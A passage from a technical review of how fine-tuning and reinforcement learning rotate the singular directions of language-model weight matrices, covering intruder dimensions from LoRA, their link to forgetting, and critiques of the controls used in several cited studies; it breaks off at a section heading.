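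He and Cao measure disagreement as the Frobenius norm of (UᵀU′)ᵀ(VᵀV′) − I, divided by the number of directions n. The score is zero if the left and right singular vectors turn identically, but even two unrelated rotations score only about √(2/n), or 0.036 for n = 1,536. A low score can therefore only be interpreted by comparison with a control. They reused the control from their singular-value comparison, the separately pretrained Qwen2.5-1.5B, which scored much higher than the fine-tuned models.

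A random update of the same size would have been a more informative control, because the rotation-cost result predicts close agreement for any small update. If the singular values are of similar size, a random update with relative displacement δ separates the input and output directions by about δ/√2 radians. For a 10% update, the angle is 4° and the score would be about 5% of the level for unrelated rotations. So a small update would produce the measured agreement with or without training. Agreement should weaken as updates get larger, and He and Cao find weaker agreement in the distilled models than in the instruction-tuned ones.

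Close singular values don't distort their score. The left and right singular vectors turn identically if and only if the product UVᵀ stays the same, and that product doesn't depend on the choice of directions within a cluster of equal singular values.

He and Cao also argue that fine-tuning keeps the subspaces that pretraining built, since the old and new directions span the same space. But this is true of any two full-rank square matrices of the same size. Any 4,096 perpendicular output directions span the whole of a 4,096-dimensional space, so a useful test has to compare smaller subspaces.

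The paper's functional experiment kept the fine-tuned output directions and singular values in every attention matrix but restored the base model's input directions. Every model then produced nonsense and scored 0% on every test. Giving the input side the same turn as the output side brought back most of the performance. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct scored 84.5 on GSM8K, compared with 85.1 originally, but fell from 48.0 to 41.3 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

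In the previous section, turning only the input side by 30° moved the example matrix by more than half its norm. In a real matrix, close singular values allow large shared turns, so reverting one side is a very large change to the weights. A change of that size would probably ruin any model, which is a simpler explanation for the collapse than He and Cao's conclusion that the shared rotation encodes the model's core knowledge.

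The second half of the experiment tests whether the small remaining disagreement matters. It mostly didn't matter in attention matrices, but it sometimes did in MLP matrices. One of the two MLP variants cut Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct's GSM8K score to 61.5 and made the distilled 14-billion-parameter Qwen model collapse.

### The reusable-basis study

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Induces a Reusable Spectral Basis for Downstream Task Adaptation*, argue that the leading singular directions hardly turn because later tasks can use them as they are. They matched directions by rank, mostly for the top 30 and for up to 200 in an extended analysis. The cosines between matched directions were high for the leading ones, and lower for lower-ranked directions and in deeper layers. Directions in attention matrices turned less than those in MLP matrices. The paper plots these cosines but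 doesn't list angles.

Much of the evidence comes from outside language. The main comparison covers 14 image models fine-tuned to classify photographs and 18 language models fine-tuned on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. The language models are mostly older ones built to analyse text, such as BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, rather than the chat and reasoning models in the rest of this report. A supplementary analysis adds three models of brain recordings. The experiments on pretraining and on random labels used only small image models.

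To explain why the dominant directions change little, Yu and colleagues divided the largest singular value of each update by the largest singular value of the pretrained matrix. The smaller this ratio, the less the top direction turned, as the bounds in the previous section imply. In a few matrices, the update was about as strong as the pretrained weights, but the top direction still barely turned. The update's own top direction lay close to the pretrained one, so fine-tuning strengthened that direction. This alignment fades quickly with rank. At rank 100, the cosine between the update's direction and the pretrained one stayed below 0.1, an angle of more than 84°.

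Two controlled experiments support the view that the stability of the dominant directions reflects something learned in pretraining. In the first, the directions of a small image model turned less during later training when it had been pretrained on 50,000 pictures rather than 1,000. In the second, the directions turned much faster when the model trained on randomly shuffled labels than on true ones. A model can only memorise random labels, which probably takes larger weight changes. Yu and colleagues did not equalise the size of the updates in either experiment, so the results can't separate the effect of the task from the effect of update size.

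Replacing the leading directions of a fine-tuned BERT model with the pretrained ones barely changed its accuracy. Exchanging the top 30 directions between copies fine-tuned on different tasks also had little effect, while random replacements clearly reduced accuracy. But if the directions barely turned, these swaps barely changed the weights, so accuracy would have stayed about the same even if the small turn had been useless.

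Yu and colleagues took the top 300 input and output directions of four MLP matrices in DeBERTa-v3-base and, for each matrix, trained only a 300-by-300 table that connects them. The four tables contain 360,000 numbers, or 0.2% of the model. The model averaged 86.7 on eight tests from GLUE, a benchmark of language understanding, compared with 88.3 for full fine-tuning and 88.6 for LoRA.

They describe this method as freezing the singular directions and adjusting their strengths. But the table has off-diagonal entries, so training can turn the singular directions freely within the two 300-dimensional subspaces, which stay fixed. Using middle or weak directions instead of the leading ones made only a modest difference, so the result provides little evidence about the leading directions in particular.

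### Whether a trained model stays inside its old subspaces

Zhu, Cong and colleagues tested this kind of restriction on Qwen2.5-VL-3B-Instruct, a model that handles text and images, after two consecutive RL stages. The first stage trained spatial reasoning and the second trained robot manipulation. For each matrix, they kept the strongest 90% of the singular directions before and after training, then looked for the matrix closest to the trained one under four restrictions. The unexplained share is the distance from this closest matrix to the trained one, divided by the distance between the old and new matrices.

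| What must stay as in the base model | Median share of the change left unexplained |
|---|---|
| Both the input and the output subspace | 87% |
| The output subspace only | 45% |
| The input subspace only | 42% |
| The singular values only | 1.8% |

The unexplained shares in the first three rows are as small as the restrictions permit, because everything else, including the singular values, was free to change. The second RL stage alone gave the same pattern. When Zhu, Cong and colleagues kept only the strongest 20% of directions, the median for fixing both subspaces rose to 99%.

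Individual matrices differ more than the medians suggest. For any single matrix, the square of the share left by fixing both subspaces is at most the sum of the squares of the shares left by fixing each one alone. The medians don't satisfy this bound, since 0.87² is 0.76 and 0.45² + 0.42² is 0.38. So in many matrices the change must lie mostly on one side, and that side must vary from matrix to matrix.

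Matrix shape probably explains this. An MLP matrix may be five times as wide as it is tall, in which case 90% of its singular directions cover only 18% of the wide side. An update with no structure would fall mostly outside the old subspace on that side. By a rough count, fixing both subspaces would leave at least 90% of such an update unexplained. For a square matrix and the strongest 20% of directions, at least 94% would be unexplained.

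The test therefore shows that a method confined to the old subspaces could not reproduce these RL updates. It doesn't show that RL favors new directions, since such a method couldn't reproduce a random update either. The percentages are shares of the update, so they don't measure how far the dominant directions rotate. Because RL updates are small, even a large share of one is a small change to the matrix. If an update is 0.2% of a matrix's norm, 87% of it is only 0.17% of the norm.

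### Updates of equal size, very different turns

The strongest evidence that displacement doesn't determine rotation comes from updates with the same norm. In *Training Specialist LLMs on Your Phone*, Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) train models without computing gradients. Their method perturbs the weights at random, runs the perturbed models, and moves the weights towards the perturbations that score best. To keep the search small, it splits each matrix into blocks of columns and trains only the singular values of each block.

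Rescaling the blocks by different amounts can turn the singular directions of the whole matrix. For example, the matrix with rows (0.75, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.75) has singular values 1 and 0.5, and its top input and output directions lie halfway between the axes. Multiplying the first column by 1.1 and the second by 0.9 turns the top input direction by 9.3° and the top output direction by 7.4°, and changes the singular values to 1.011 and 0.489. Multiplying both columns by 1.1 would raise both singular values by 10% and leave the directions unchanged.

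Tan and colleagues applied random updates of 3% of each matrix's norm to 12 matrices of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and measured the principal angles between the leading subspaces before and after. Random block rescaling turned the left and right subspaces by about 9°, four times as far as a dense random update, which changes every entry independently.

The difference probably arises because rescaling multiplies the existing weights, so it changes each direction in proportion to its strength, while a dense random update affects strong and weak directions equally. In a matrix with 1,536 directions and a stable rank of 150, the largest singular value is about 3.2 times the root-mean-square singular value. For updates of equal norm, the entries that tilt the top direction would be about three times as large under rescaling as under a dense random update.

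The rescaling in this test was random, so the extra turning came from which numbers were changed, not from learning.

Most of the accuracy gained in training depended on the rotation of the singular directions. When Tan and colleagues combined the trained directions with the original singular values, 95.1% of the gain remained on mathematics problems and 95.8% on Countdown, a number puzzle. When they combined the trained singular values with the original directions, 15% of the gain remained on mathematics and none on Countdown.

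### Which weights reinforcement learning changes

*The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examines which entries of a weight matrix change in training. It rebuilds the base matrix from only its strongest singular components and makes a mask of the largest entries in the result. These are the principal weights, the entries through which the dominant directions mainly act. A second mask marks the base weights closest to zero. The study then measures how often each mask overlaps with the entries that training changed.

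The random baseline is the share of entries that the mask covers, so a mask covering half of the entries would contain half of the changes by chance. RL changed the principal weights less often than this baseline and the near-zero weights more often. Supervised training favoured the principal weights. The study infers that RL learns away from the dominant directions, while supervised training modifies them.

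Rounding could produce part of this pattern. The study counts a weight as changed if its stored bf16 value differs, and a change of 0.0001 alters the stored value of a weight near 0.01 but is rounded away for one near 0.1. Principal weights tend to be large, so an update of uniform size would also seem to avoid them. Rounding matters much less for supervised updates because they are larger. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues include rounding in their explanation but think it exaggerates a real tendency to avoid principal weights. Separating the two effects would require comparing the unrounded updates, entry by entry, with a random update of equal norm.

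Even a real preference would limit rotation only loosely, because a mask of large entries is not a subspace, and changing a small entry can still tilt a dominant direction. In the running example, the concentrated update changed an entry that was zero in the base matrix and turned the top output direction by 8.1°.

### Rotation and out-of-domain accuracy

Jin, Lv and colleagues tried to connect rotation with forgetting. They trained models on the card game 24, in which players combine four numbers to make 24, first with supervised training and then with RL. They tested the models on an altered version of the game that the training had not covered. Supervised training had lowered accuracy on the altered game, and RL recovered part of the loss. Accuracy rose from 8.97% to 15.38% for an 11-billion-parameter Llama model and from 17.09% to 19.66% for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

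The singular directions changed more than the singular values did, and the strongest and weakest directions turned the most. When Jin and colleagues restored the old directions for the top 20% of singular values, or in the first quarter of the layers, the model recovered 70% to 80% of its performance on the altered game. They conclude that the model loses this ability during supervised training because the directions turn, and that RL partly undoes the drift.

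A correlation between rotation and lost accuracy would be weak evidence that rotation causes the drop in accuracy. Longer training and higher learning rates enlarge the update, and a larger update both turns the directions further and tends to cause more forgetting. Rotation and lost accuracy would therefore rise together even if another part of the update caused the drop.

Restoring the old directions is an intervention, so it is better evidence, but it has a similar weakness. It also moves the weights back towards a model that still had the ability, so removing almost any large part of the update might help. The missing control is to remove a random part of the update with equal norm, as Qi and colleagues did for the diagonal part of updates. If that recovered much less accuracy, the directions themselves would be the likely cause.

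Yu and colleagues found no statistically significant relationship between rotation and accuracy on the fine-tuned task across their image and language models, after correcting for the number of comparisons. They attribute this to the variety of training recipes, since a model whose recipe hardly changes the pretrained layers keeps its directions whether or not it learns the task well. They measured accuracy only on the task each model was trained on, so rotation could still be related to performance on other tasks.

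Yu and colleagues found that the dominant directions turned least in the earliest layers, but Jin and colleagues recovered most of the lost accuracy by restoring only the first quarter of the layers. The models and tasks were different, so the results may not conflict. If both hold for the same model, a small turn in an early layer can reduce accuracy more than a larger turn in a later layer, perhaps because it alters the input to every later layer.

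## New dominant directions created by low-rank updates

The updates in the previous sections mostly rotate singular directions that a matrix already has. A concentrated update can also add an intruder dimension, a dominant singular direction that resembles none of the original ones. Shuttleworth and colleagues regularly found intruder dimensions in models fine-tuned with LoRA and almost never in fully fine-tuned ones. They argue that these dimensions cause much of LoRA's forgetting.

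### Counting intruders

Shuttleworth and colleagues count intruders by computing the SVD of each weight matrix before and after fine-tuning. They take the ten strongest output directions of the fine-tuned matrix and compute the absolute cosine between each of them and every output direction of the base matrix. A direction is an intruder if its largest absolute cosine is below a chosen threshold, often 0.5. At that threshold, an intruder is more than 60° away from every base direction. A model's count is the total over all its weight matrices. Directions that only swap ranks are not counted, because each is compared with every base direction.

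An intruder can still lie inside the space that the base directions span. In three dimensions, a vector that makes equal angles with all three axes has a cosine of 1/√3 = 0.58 with each, so no vector can be an intruder at a threshold of 0.5. In 4,096 dimensions, the vector with equal entries has a cosine of only 1/64 = 0.016 with each axis, although the axes span the whole space. Shuttleworth and colleagues make this argument in an appendix. A full-rank square matrix already spans every output direction, so an intruder is new only in the sense that none of the base matrix's singular directions was close to it.

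The definition can also count a harmless change as an intruder. Suppose a base matrix has five almost equal singular values, and a tiny update mixes their directions so that the new top direction is an equal mix of all five. Its cosine with each is 1/√5 ≈ 0.45, so it counts as an intruder at a threshold of 0.5, even though the five directions still span the same subspace. This is probably rare in practice, since full fine-tuning produced almost no intruders even at thresholds of 0.6 to 0.9.

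*VeFA* (Wang, Gu and Huang, 2025) defines intruders using a subspace. Base matrices have full rank mathematically, but some of their singular values are as small as 10⁻⁵, so the definition uses only the strongest base directions that together hold a chosen share of the energy. A direction is an intruder if almost none of its squared length lies in the subspace they span. This definition solves the problem of the five mixed directions.

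They also object that reordering a layer's hidden units changes the cosines without changing what the model computes. Their definition has the same weakness, because reordering can also change subspaces. For example, swapping the rows of diag(1, 0) moves its dominant output subspace from the first axis to the second. This hardly matters, because we wouldn't expect fine-tuning to reorder units.

### Effects of rank, α and learning rate

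Shuttleworth and colleagues found intruders in copies of LLaMA2-7B fine-tuned with LoRA at ranks up to 256, but not in a rank-2,048 copy fine-tuned on mathematics. In RoBERTa, trained on six classification tasks, ranks up to 16 consistently produced intruders and rank 64 produced few or none. Changing the random seed made almost no difference. Four variants of LoRA also produced intruders. When the researchers searched all the directions of a matrix instead of only the top ten, LoRA still usually had more intruders than full fine-tuning, but the two methods had similar numbers on code.

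They infer that intruders disappear as the rank rises and the update becomes less like a low-rank one. Their RoBERTa runs don't isolate the effect of rank, because they kept the product of α and the learning rate at 0.0024 and set α = 2r. The learning rate therefore fell from 0.0012 at rank 1 to 0.000019 at rank 64. The higher-rank runs may have had fewer intruders because their updates were weaker.

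Xie and Alanwar did keep the learning rate fixed and found the opposite trend. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B on mathematics with α = 2r and counted the weight matrices with at least one intruder at a threshold of 0.5.

| Rank (learning rate 2 × 10⁻⁴) | Matrices with an intruder | Learning rate (rank 256) | Matrices with an intruder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 49% | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 0% |
| 32 | 61% | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 3% |
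| 64 | 66% | 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 27% |
| 128 | 75% | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 91% |
| 256 | 91% | 4 × 10⁻⁴ | 93% |
| | | 8 × 10⁻⁴ | 100% |

The base model matters as much as the recipe. The same rank-256 recipe gave 91% on Mistral-7B, 8% to 17% on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and 0% on OLMo 2 7B.

Shuttleworth and colleagues also compared α = 2r with a fixed α of 8 in RoBERTa. Both settings were equally accurate on the target tasks, but with α = 8 the models had intruders at every rank and forgot more. Their updates were also more concentrated. At r = 768, the effective rank stayed below 50 with α = 8 and above 100 with α = 2r. A higher learning rate may again be the reason. If they kept the product of α and the learning rate the same, the learning rate at rank 64 was 16 times higher with α = 8.

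LoRA also makes intruders more likely because its update is the product of two matrices, B and A, and multiplying them exaggerates the differences between their singular values. If A and B each have singular values of 2 and 1 and their directions line up, the product has singular values of 4 and 1. When Shuttleworth and colleagues gave A equal singular values, froze it and trained only B, the number of intruders fell sharply.

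### When a random update becomes visible

A concentrated update creates a new dominant direction only above a certain strength. For example, let W be a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix of independent random entries with variance 1/4096. Its largest singular value is close to 2, and its Frobenius norm is close to 64. A rank-one update adds θuvᵀ to W, where u and v are random unit vectors and θ is the strength.

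Suppose the sum has a singular value z above all those of W, with output direction x and input direction y. Let q be the overlap uᵀx and p the overlap vᵀy. In the coordinates where W is diagonal, the equations for x and y give

xᵢ = θ(z p uᵢ + σᵢ q vᵢ) / (z² − σᵢ²)

Multiply both sides by uᵢ and add up over i. The left side becomes q. On the right, each uᵢ² averages 1/4096, while the products uᵢvᵢ have random signs and cancel. This leaves q = θφ(z)p, where φ(z) is the average of z/(z² − σᵢ²) over all the singular values of W. The same steps for y give p = θφ(z)q. Both equations can hold only if

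φ(z) = 1/θ

φ(z) falls as z rises, so it is largest at the top edge of W's singular values. For this matrix, φ(2) = 1, and the equation has no solution when the update's strength θ is below 1. When θ is above 1, the solution is z = θ + 1/θ.

Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2011), in *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations*, prove a general version for rectangular matrices with other spectra. They also prove that, in this square case, the squared overlap between the new top direction and u is 1 − 1/θ² above the threshold and zero below it. Both results are limits for very large matrices.

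| Update strength θ | Relative displacement | Largest singular value | Squared overlap with the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.4% | 2 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 1.7% | 2.01 | 0.17 |
| 1.5 | 2.3% | 2.17 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 4.7% | 3.33 | 0.89 |

The threshold of 1 corresponds to a relative displacement of 1.6% and is half of W's largest singular value. An update weaker than that singular value can still create a new dominant direction because W already has many directions almost as strong as its top one, and the new direction combines the update with small amounts of them. At an update strength of 1.5, the remaining 44% of the new direction's squared length is spread over thousands of base directions. The new direction has a cosine of only about 0.07 with a typical one of the strongest base directions, so it counts as an intruder.

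The gradual growth in the table resembles what Shuttleworth and colleagues saw during LoRA training, where an intruder rose through the ranking as its singular value grew, and its direction changed as it rose. They explained intruders with a simpler condition, that the update is stronger than the largest singular value of W. That condition is sufficient, but for this matrix an update half that strong is enough.

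A dense random update with the same Frobenius norm of 1.5 has a spectral norm of only about 0.05. Adding it to W gives another random matrix with slightly larger entries, and the largest singular value rises from 2 to about 2.0005. Even a dense update as large as W would raise the largest singular value only to 2.83. Such an update would turn the existing directions a long way, but it wouldn't create a new one whose singular value stands apart from the rest.

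Updates of intermediate rank fall in between. If 16 random directions share the update equally, each has a quarter of the total norm, so the relative displacement must reach about 6% before any of them emerges.

### A threshold for real weight matrices

Xie and Alanwar applied the same condition to pretrained weights, using their measured singular values in place of a random matrix's. The calculation has four steps:

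1. Compute the singular values of W, and choose a point z₀ slightly above the largest.
2. Compute φ(z₀), averaging over the min(m, n) singular values of the m-by-n matrix.
3. With c as the shorter side of W divided by the longer, compute D = φ(z₀)[cφ(z₀) + (1 − c)/z₀]. The critical strength is θ̄ = 1/√D.
4. Divide by the strongest singular value of the LoRA update: s* = θ̄ / ((α/r)σ₁(BA)).

The result, s*, is the factor by which the trained update would have to be multiplied for an intruder to appear. If s* is below 1, the matrix should already have an intruder.

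Every term in the average φ(z₀) is at least 1/z₀, so θ̄ cannot exceed z₀, which is about σ₁. The value of θ̄ is close to σ₁ when most singular values are far below σ₁, and smaller when many are near σ₁, as in the random matrix.

Xie and Alanwar fit nothing to data, but they must choose z₀, because φ becomes infinite at σ₁. Moving z₀ from 0.01% to 3% above σ₁ changed θ̄ by a typical factor of 2.2 to 2.4 on five of the seven base models in their main study. The typical factor was 3.4 to 4.3 on the other two, OLMoE-1B-7B (which sends each token through only some of its MLPs) and FLAN-T5-XL (which uses separate layers to process the prompt and generate the answer). These changes are large, given that the test counts agreement within a factor of two as success.

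To test the prediction, they trained 18 LoRA adapters (the trained pairs of A and B matrices) on these seven models, at ranks 16 and 256. For each of the 9,840 adapted matrices, they multiplied the update by 25 factors spanning two orders of magnitude and recorded the first factor at which an intruder appeared. The predicted threshold was within a factor of two of the measured threshold for 82% of matrices, above the 70% they had set as a pass mark. The rank correlation between predicted and measured thresholds was weaker, averaging 0.66 and ranging from 0.33 to 0.86 across adapters.

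| Prediction | Within a factor of two | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| θ̄, with z₀ just above the largest singular value | 82% | 0.66 |
| σ₁ in place of θ̄ | 71% | 0.72 |
| The adapter's median measured threshold, for every matrix | 83% | none |
| Geometric mean of two versions of θ̄ | 98% | 0.83 |

Computing the median in the third row requires the measurements it is supposed to replace, so it is not a true prediction. Still, it shows that an 82% hit rate is easy to reach when thresholds within an adapter are similar. Xie and Alanwar regard the ranking of matrices as stronger evidence, but the cruder σ₁ condition ranks the matrices slightly better than their main version does.

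The last row is more convincing. A few isolated large singular values can make θ̄ too high, so Xie and Alanwar averaged it with a version that ignores those values. They chose this average after seeing results from their own adapters, but on six adapters that other people had trained and uploaded, it was within a factor of two for 99.7% of matrices, with a rank correlation of 0.90.

Intruders consistently appeared at update strengths 1.2 to 1.5 times lower than the main version of the formula predicts. The formula assumes that the update's strongest component has random directions, and using its measured overlap with the base directions instead closed about half of the gap. A LoRA update also has up to r components, any of which might cross the threshold first. Correcting for both effects raised the typical ratio of measured to predicted thresholds from 0.80 to 0.95.

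A strong update doesn't necessarily create a new dominant direction. Xie and Alanwar built five artificial updates with equal Frobenius norms for about 24 matrices of Qwen2.5-7B. They set the norm at twice θ̄, so a single random component should emerge when they multiply the update by 0.5.

| Artificial update | Result |
|---|---|
| One component with random directions | Intruder in every matrix, typically at 0.5 |
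| 16 components with random directions | Intruders at about 3 times that strength |
| One component along the top base directions | No intruder at any strength |
| Many components along the top base directions | No intruder at any strength |
| One component along weaker base directions | A new large singular value at about 0.5, but no intruder |

Adding 0.7 to the final entry of diag(1, 0.5, 0.4) in the running example reproduces the last row. The result is diag(1, 0.5, 1.1), so the third axis replaces the first as the top direction. A count of intruders would miss this change because the third axis was already a singular direction of the base matrix.

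### Why full fine-tuning creates almost none

Xie and Alanwar also fully fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on the same data for the same number of steps. They used the participation ratio, which equals n when n directions have equal strength, to measure how many directions each update was spread across. The ratio was about 385 for Qwen and 345 for Llama. The strongest component outside the base matrix's dominant subspace was typically 0.5% of θ̄ for Qwen and 0.8% for Llama, 100 to 200 times below the threshold. At most 0.5% of the matrices had an intruder.

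They attribute the contrast with LoRA to the spread of the update, but their figures suggest that size matters too. An update with a participation ratio of 385 has a largest singular value of at least 1/√385, or about 1/20, of its Frobenius norm. If that singular value is 0.5% of θ̄, the whole update has a norm of at most 10% of θ̄. Even if the update were concentrated in one direction, it would fall well short of the threshold. The same calculation for Llama gives 15%. This reasoning would fail if most of the update lay inside the dominant subspace, because the measured component excludes that part.

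The larger supervised updates that Qi and colleagues measured are probably also below the threshold. By the rough estimate in the section on singular values, the strongest update had a spectral norm of about 22% of σ₁, and the threshold for a random square matrix is 50% of σ₁. The threshold could be lower for a matrix with many more singular values close to the largest one.

### Whether intruders cause forgetting

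Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa with LoRA at several learning rates and found a rank correlation of 0.97 between the number of intruders and forgetting, measured as the rise in loss on text like the model's pretraining data. For LLaMA2-7B the correlation was 0.59. Higher learning rates produce stronger updates, which could cause both the intruders and the forgetting, so they tested whether intruders cause forgetting by changing the weights directly. In each matrix, they multiplied the strongest intruder's singular value by a factor λ between 0 and 1 and left the rest of the matrix unchanged. The table gives the percentage changes in accuracy on the fine-tuning task and in forgetting for LLaMA2-7B.

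| Fine-tuning data and rank | Accuracy, λ = 0.3 | Forgetting, λ = 0.3 | Accuracy, λ = 0.7 | Forgetting, λ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 16 | −15.0 | −46.5 | −2.7 | −28.2 |
| Mathematics, 64 | −5.8 | −29.1 | +0.3 | −14.2 |
| Mathematics, 256 | −0.1 | −33.3 | +0.5 | −15.5 |
| Code, 16 | −1.6 | −37.5 | −0.1 | −13.2 |
| Code, 64 | −5.0 | −12.7 | +0.3 | −4.3 |
| Code, 256 | −4.3 | −12.8 | −0.9 | −7.0 |

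The highlighted result, a third less forgetting with a 0.1% loss of accuracy, is the best case at λ = 0.3. The same factor reduced accuracy by 15% in the rank-16 mathematics model. The milder factor of 0.7 gives a better trade-off between forgetting and accuracy in most rows, and it never reduced accuracy by more than 2.7%.

The control experiment shrank a neighbouring base direction with a similar singular value, which made forgetting worse. This rules out that shrinking any strong direction helps. But shrinking a base direction removes something the model learned in pretraining, while shrinking an intruder partly undoes fine-tuning. A better control would undo an equally large part of the update that isn't an intruder.

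Shuttleworth and colleagues also trained RoBERTa on six tasks in turn, merging the LoRA update into the weights after each task and starting a new one. Before testing the model on a task, they retrained the final classification layer for that task, so the scores measure what the rest of the model retained. LoRA matched full fine-tuning on the first task, but at every rank it then lost performance on earlier tasks faster. The lowest ranks, which had the most intruders, lost the most. With LoRA, each task added its own intruders, while full fine-tuning kept the base directions largely intact. If these runs used the same learning-rate rule as before, the lowest ranks also had the highest learning rates, so the comparison between ranks is weaker evidence than the one between LoRA and full fine-tuning.

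Xie and Alanwar tested whether forgetting begins at the same update size as intruders. They multiplied whole updates by increasing factors and measured perplexity on Wikipedia text. Perplexity is the number of equally likely next tokens that would leave the model as uncertain as it is. They defined the onset of forgetting as the factor at which perplexity reached 1.5 times the base model's. Across 16 adapters, the onset had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the adapter's median intruder threshold and came at 0.8 to 2.3 times that threshold.

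In a second batch of models and settings, forgetting began at 0.28 to 2.97 times the median threshold, a wider range than in the first. The lowest ratio came from a rank-16 adapter for Gemma 2 9B, where forgetting began long before a typical matrix had an intruder.

They then compared two interventions with the same total Frobenius norm. One strengthened the update only in matrices predicted to be above their thresholds, and the other only in matrices predicted to be below. In the rank-256 Mistral adapter, the first intervention raised perplexity from 4.9 to 9,340 and the second raised it to 39, a 240-fold difference. The first caused 1.56 times as much additional perplexity as the second on Qwen, and about 1.5 times as much on Llama.

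The Mistral figure overstates the difference. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, and the loss rose by 7.6 for one group and 2.1 for the other, a ratio of 3.6. The groups were also very unequal in size, since 221 of the 224 Mistral matrices in the study were predicted to be above the threshold. Concentrating the whole norm in the other three matrices is a different intervention from spreading it over nearly the entire model. The Qwen comparison, with 143 matrices against 53, is fairer, and its effect is modest.

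### Capping α

If intruders cause forgetting, keeping each matrix below its threshold should reduce it. Xie and Alanwar lowered α separately for each matrix so that the strongest component would end training at 70% of θ̄. They calibrated this with an earlier training run and have not tested whether the calibration transfers between model families. They tried the cap on Mistral at rank 256, where the standard training recipe produced intruders in 91% of matrices.

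| Training recipe | Rise in perplexity on Wikipedia text | HellaSwag (0.626 before fine-tuning) | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.71 | 0.534 | 64.6% |
| α capped for each matrix | 1.77 | 0.578 to 0.585 | 66.0% to 68.4% |
| Half the learning rate | 1.12 | 0.590 | 68.8% |

HellaSwag tests common sense. The ranges in the second row cover several capped variants. The cap cut forgetting by 62% without reducing mathematics performance, but uniformly reducing α to match the average strength under the cap worked about as well. Per-matrix caps had a 16% advantage in perplexity but no confirmed advantage in accuracy. Halving the learning rate reduced forgetting even more. The benefit therefore came mostly from weakening the update, and choosing the strength for each matrix added little.

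The threshold may still be useful for deciding whether a model needs a weaker update. Qwen was safe by this threshold under the ordinary recipe, and the cap barely changed its forgetting (a rise of 0.34 instead of 0.35). Raising the update towards the threshold in Qwen's safer matrices increased forgetting to 0.99.

### Explanations that don't depend on intruders

*Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting In LoRA via Mean-Field Attention Dynamics* (Koubbi, Hernandez and Boussard, 2024) attributes forgetting to shifts that an update causes in a model's internal vectors. It studies a simplified transformer with one attention head and the same weights in every layer. Tokens move a little at each layer, like particles. Under suitable conditions they all converge on the top direction of the value matrix, and an update changes where they converge.

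Take a symmetric update, and let a be its effect along that top direction, b the part that tilts the direction towards others, and E the part acting only among the others. Koubbi and colleagues show that the new point stays near the old one if

gap + a > 2‖b‖ + ‖E‖

where the gap separates the top two eigenvalues of the value matrix and ‖E‖ is a spectral norm. Strengthening the top direction makes the model more stable, and a narrow gap makes it more fragile. This resembles Wedin's condition, which failed on every real layer that Xie and Alanwar tested, but here it governs the tokens' final position as well as the direction itself.

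Their theory also predicts that random updates, drawn independently for each layer, average out over depth until the updates' norm reaches a critical scale, and that rank shouldn't matter for a fixed Frobenius norm. They checked this by adding Gaussian matrices of ranks 4 to 256 to Qwen3-0.6B. The loss rose sharply once the Frobenius norm was large enough, and the curves were the same for every rank.

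This is hard to explain if intruders cause the damage. A random rank-4 update concentrates its norm in far fewer directions than a rank-256 update, so it should cross the intruder threshold at roughly an eighth of the norm. The low-rank curves should then have risen much earlier than they did. Xie and Alanwar's experiment with artificial updates doesn't settle this, because it measured where intruders appeared and not how much the model forgot.

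The rank of trained LoRA updates affected forgetting, which Koubbi and colleagues' theory doesn't fully capture. They found that trained updates align more with the base matrix's top input direction than random updates of the same rank would, especially at ranks 8 and 32. Xie and Alanwar's formula fits best when an update's strongest component has random directions. Both results can hold because a LoRA update has several components, and one can align with an old direction while another creates a new one.

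Depth also matters in the theory, because a small update can leave the tokens close to their old paths for many layers and then push them away. In Qwen3-0.6B, Koubbi and colleagues looked for the first layer where the fine-tuned model's internal vectors differed from the base model's by more than 20%. Over the course of training, that layer moved from about layer 28, the last, to about layer 16. Measurements on a single weight matrix can't detect this accumulation. However, the theory's simplified model leaves out MLPs and differences between layers, so the exact depths at which it predicts tokens will leave their old paths don't apply to real transformers.

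In *Multiplicative Modulation for Adaptation*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose that forgetting happens when an update moves a matrix's outputs outside their original span. Multiplying the rows or columns of W by positive numbers keeps the relevant span the same, while adding LoRA's BA can change it. They trained five models, with 774 million to 70 billion parameters, on eight text domains in sequence. Rescaling the attention output and MLP down matrices left perplexity on the earlier domains 7% to 13% better than in the pretrained model, while LoRA left it 18% to 36% worse.

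The cause Yao and colleagues propose doesn't fit the matrices they adapted. The attention output matrix of GPT-2 Large is square (1,280 by 1,280), so if it has full rank, LoRA can't move its columns outside their original span. Yao and colleagues also say that rescaling leaves the singular directions unchanged, which isn't true in general. In the earlier two-by-two example, multiplying the columns by 1.1 and 0.9 turned the top input direction by 9.3°. Their own measurements also show some turning. After the eight domains, the top ten directions had an overlap score with the original ones of 0.91 under rescaling and 0.53 under LoRA.

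Update size explains part of that difference, since the average relative displacement was 10% for rescaling and 24% for LoRA. The update's alignment with the base directions probably explains more. Rescaling multiplies what is already in W, so its update is built from the base directions. Xie and Alanwar's artificial updates along the top base directions never created an intruder.

Yao and colleagues also tested LoRA with 16 short training sequences from each earlier domain mixed into the later training. GPT-2 Large's perplexity on the earlier domains ended 13.7% better than the pretrained model's, compared with 13.4% better for rescaling and 11.7% worse for the same LoRA setup without the old data. An additive low-rank update can therefore preserve earlier abilities if the later training data still include examples that use them.

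## Training methods that protect the dominant directions

The methods in this section restrict which parts of a weight matrix training can change, or how far it can change them. They need little or no old data. Mixing old data into later training also preserves earlier abilities, but it doesn't restrict the update.

The methods are easiest to compare by splitting the update into the four blocks used in Cai and Zhang's bounds. The top block connects dominant inputs to dominant outputs. The first mixed block connects dominant inputs to other outputs, and the second connects other inputs to dominant outputs. These two mixed blocks turn the dominant directions. The remaining block involves no dominant directions. In a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix with k = 128, the top block holds 0.1% of the entries, the mixed blocks 6% and the remaining block 94%.

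### Starting LoRA in strong or weak directions

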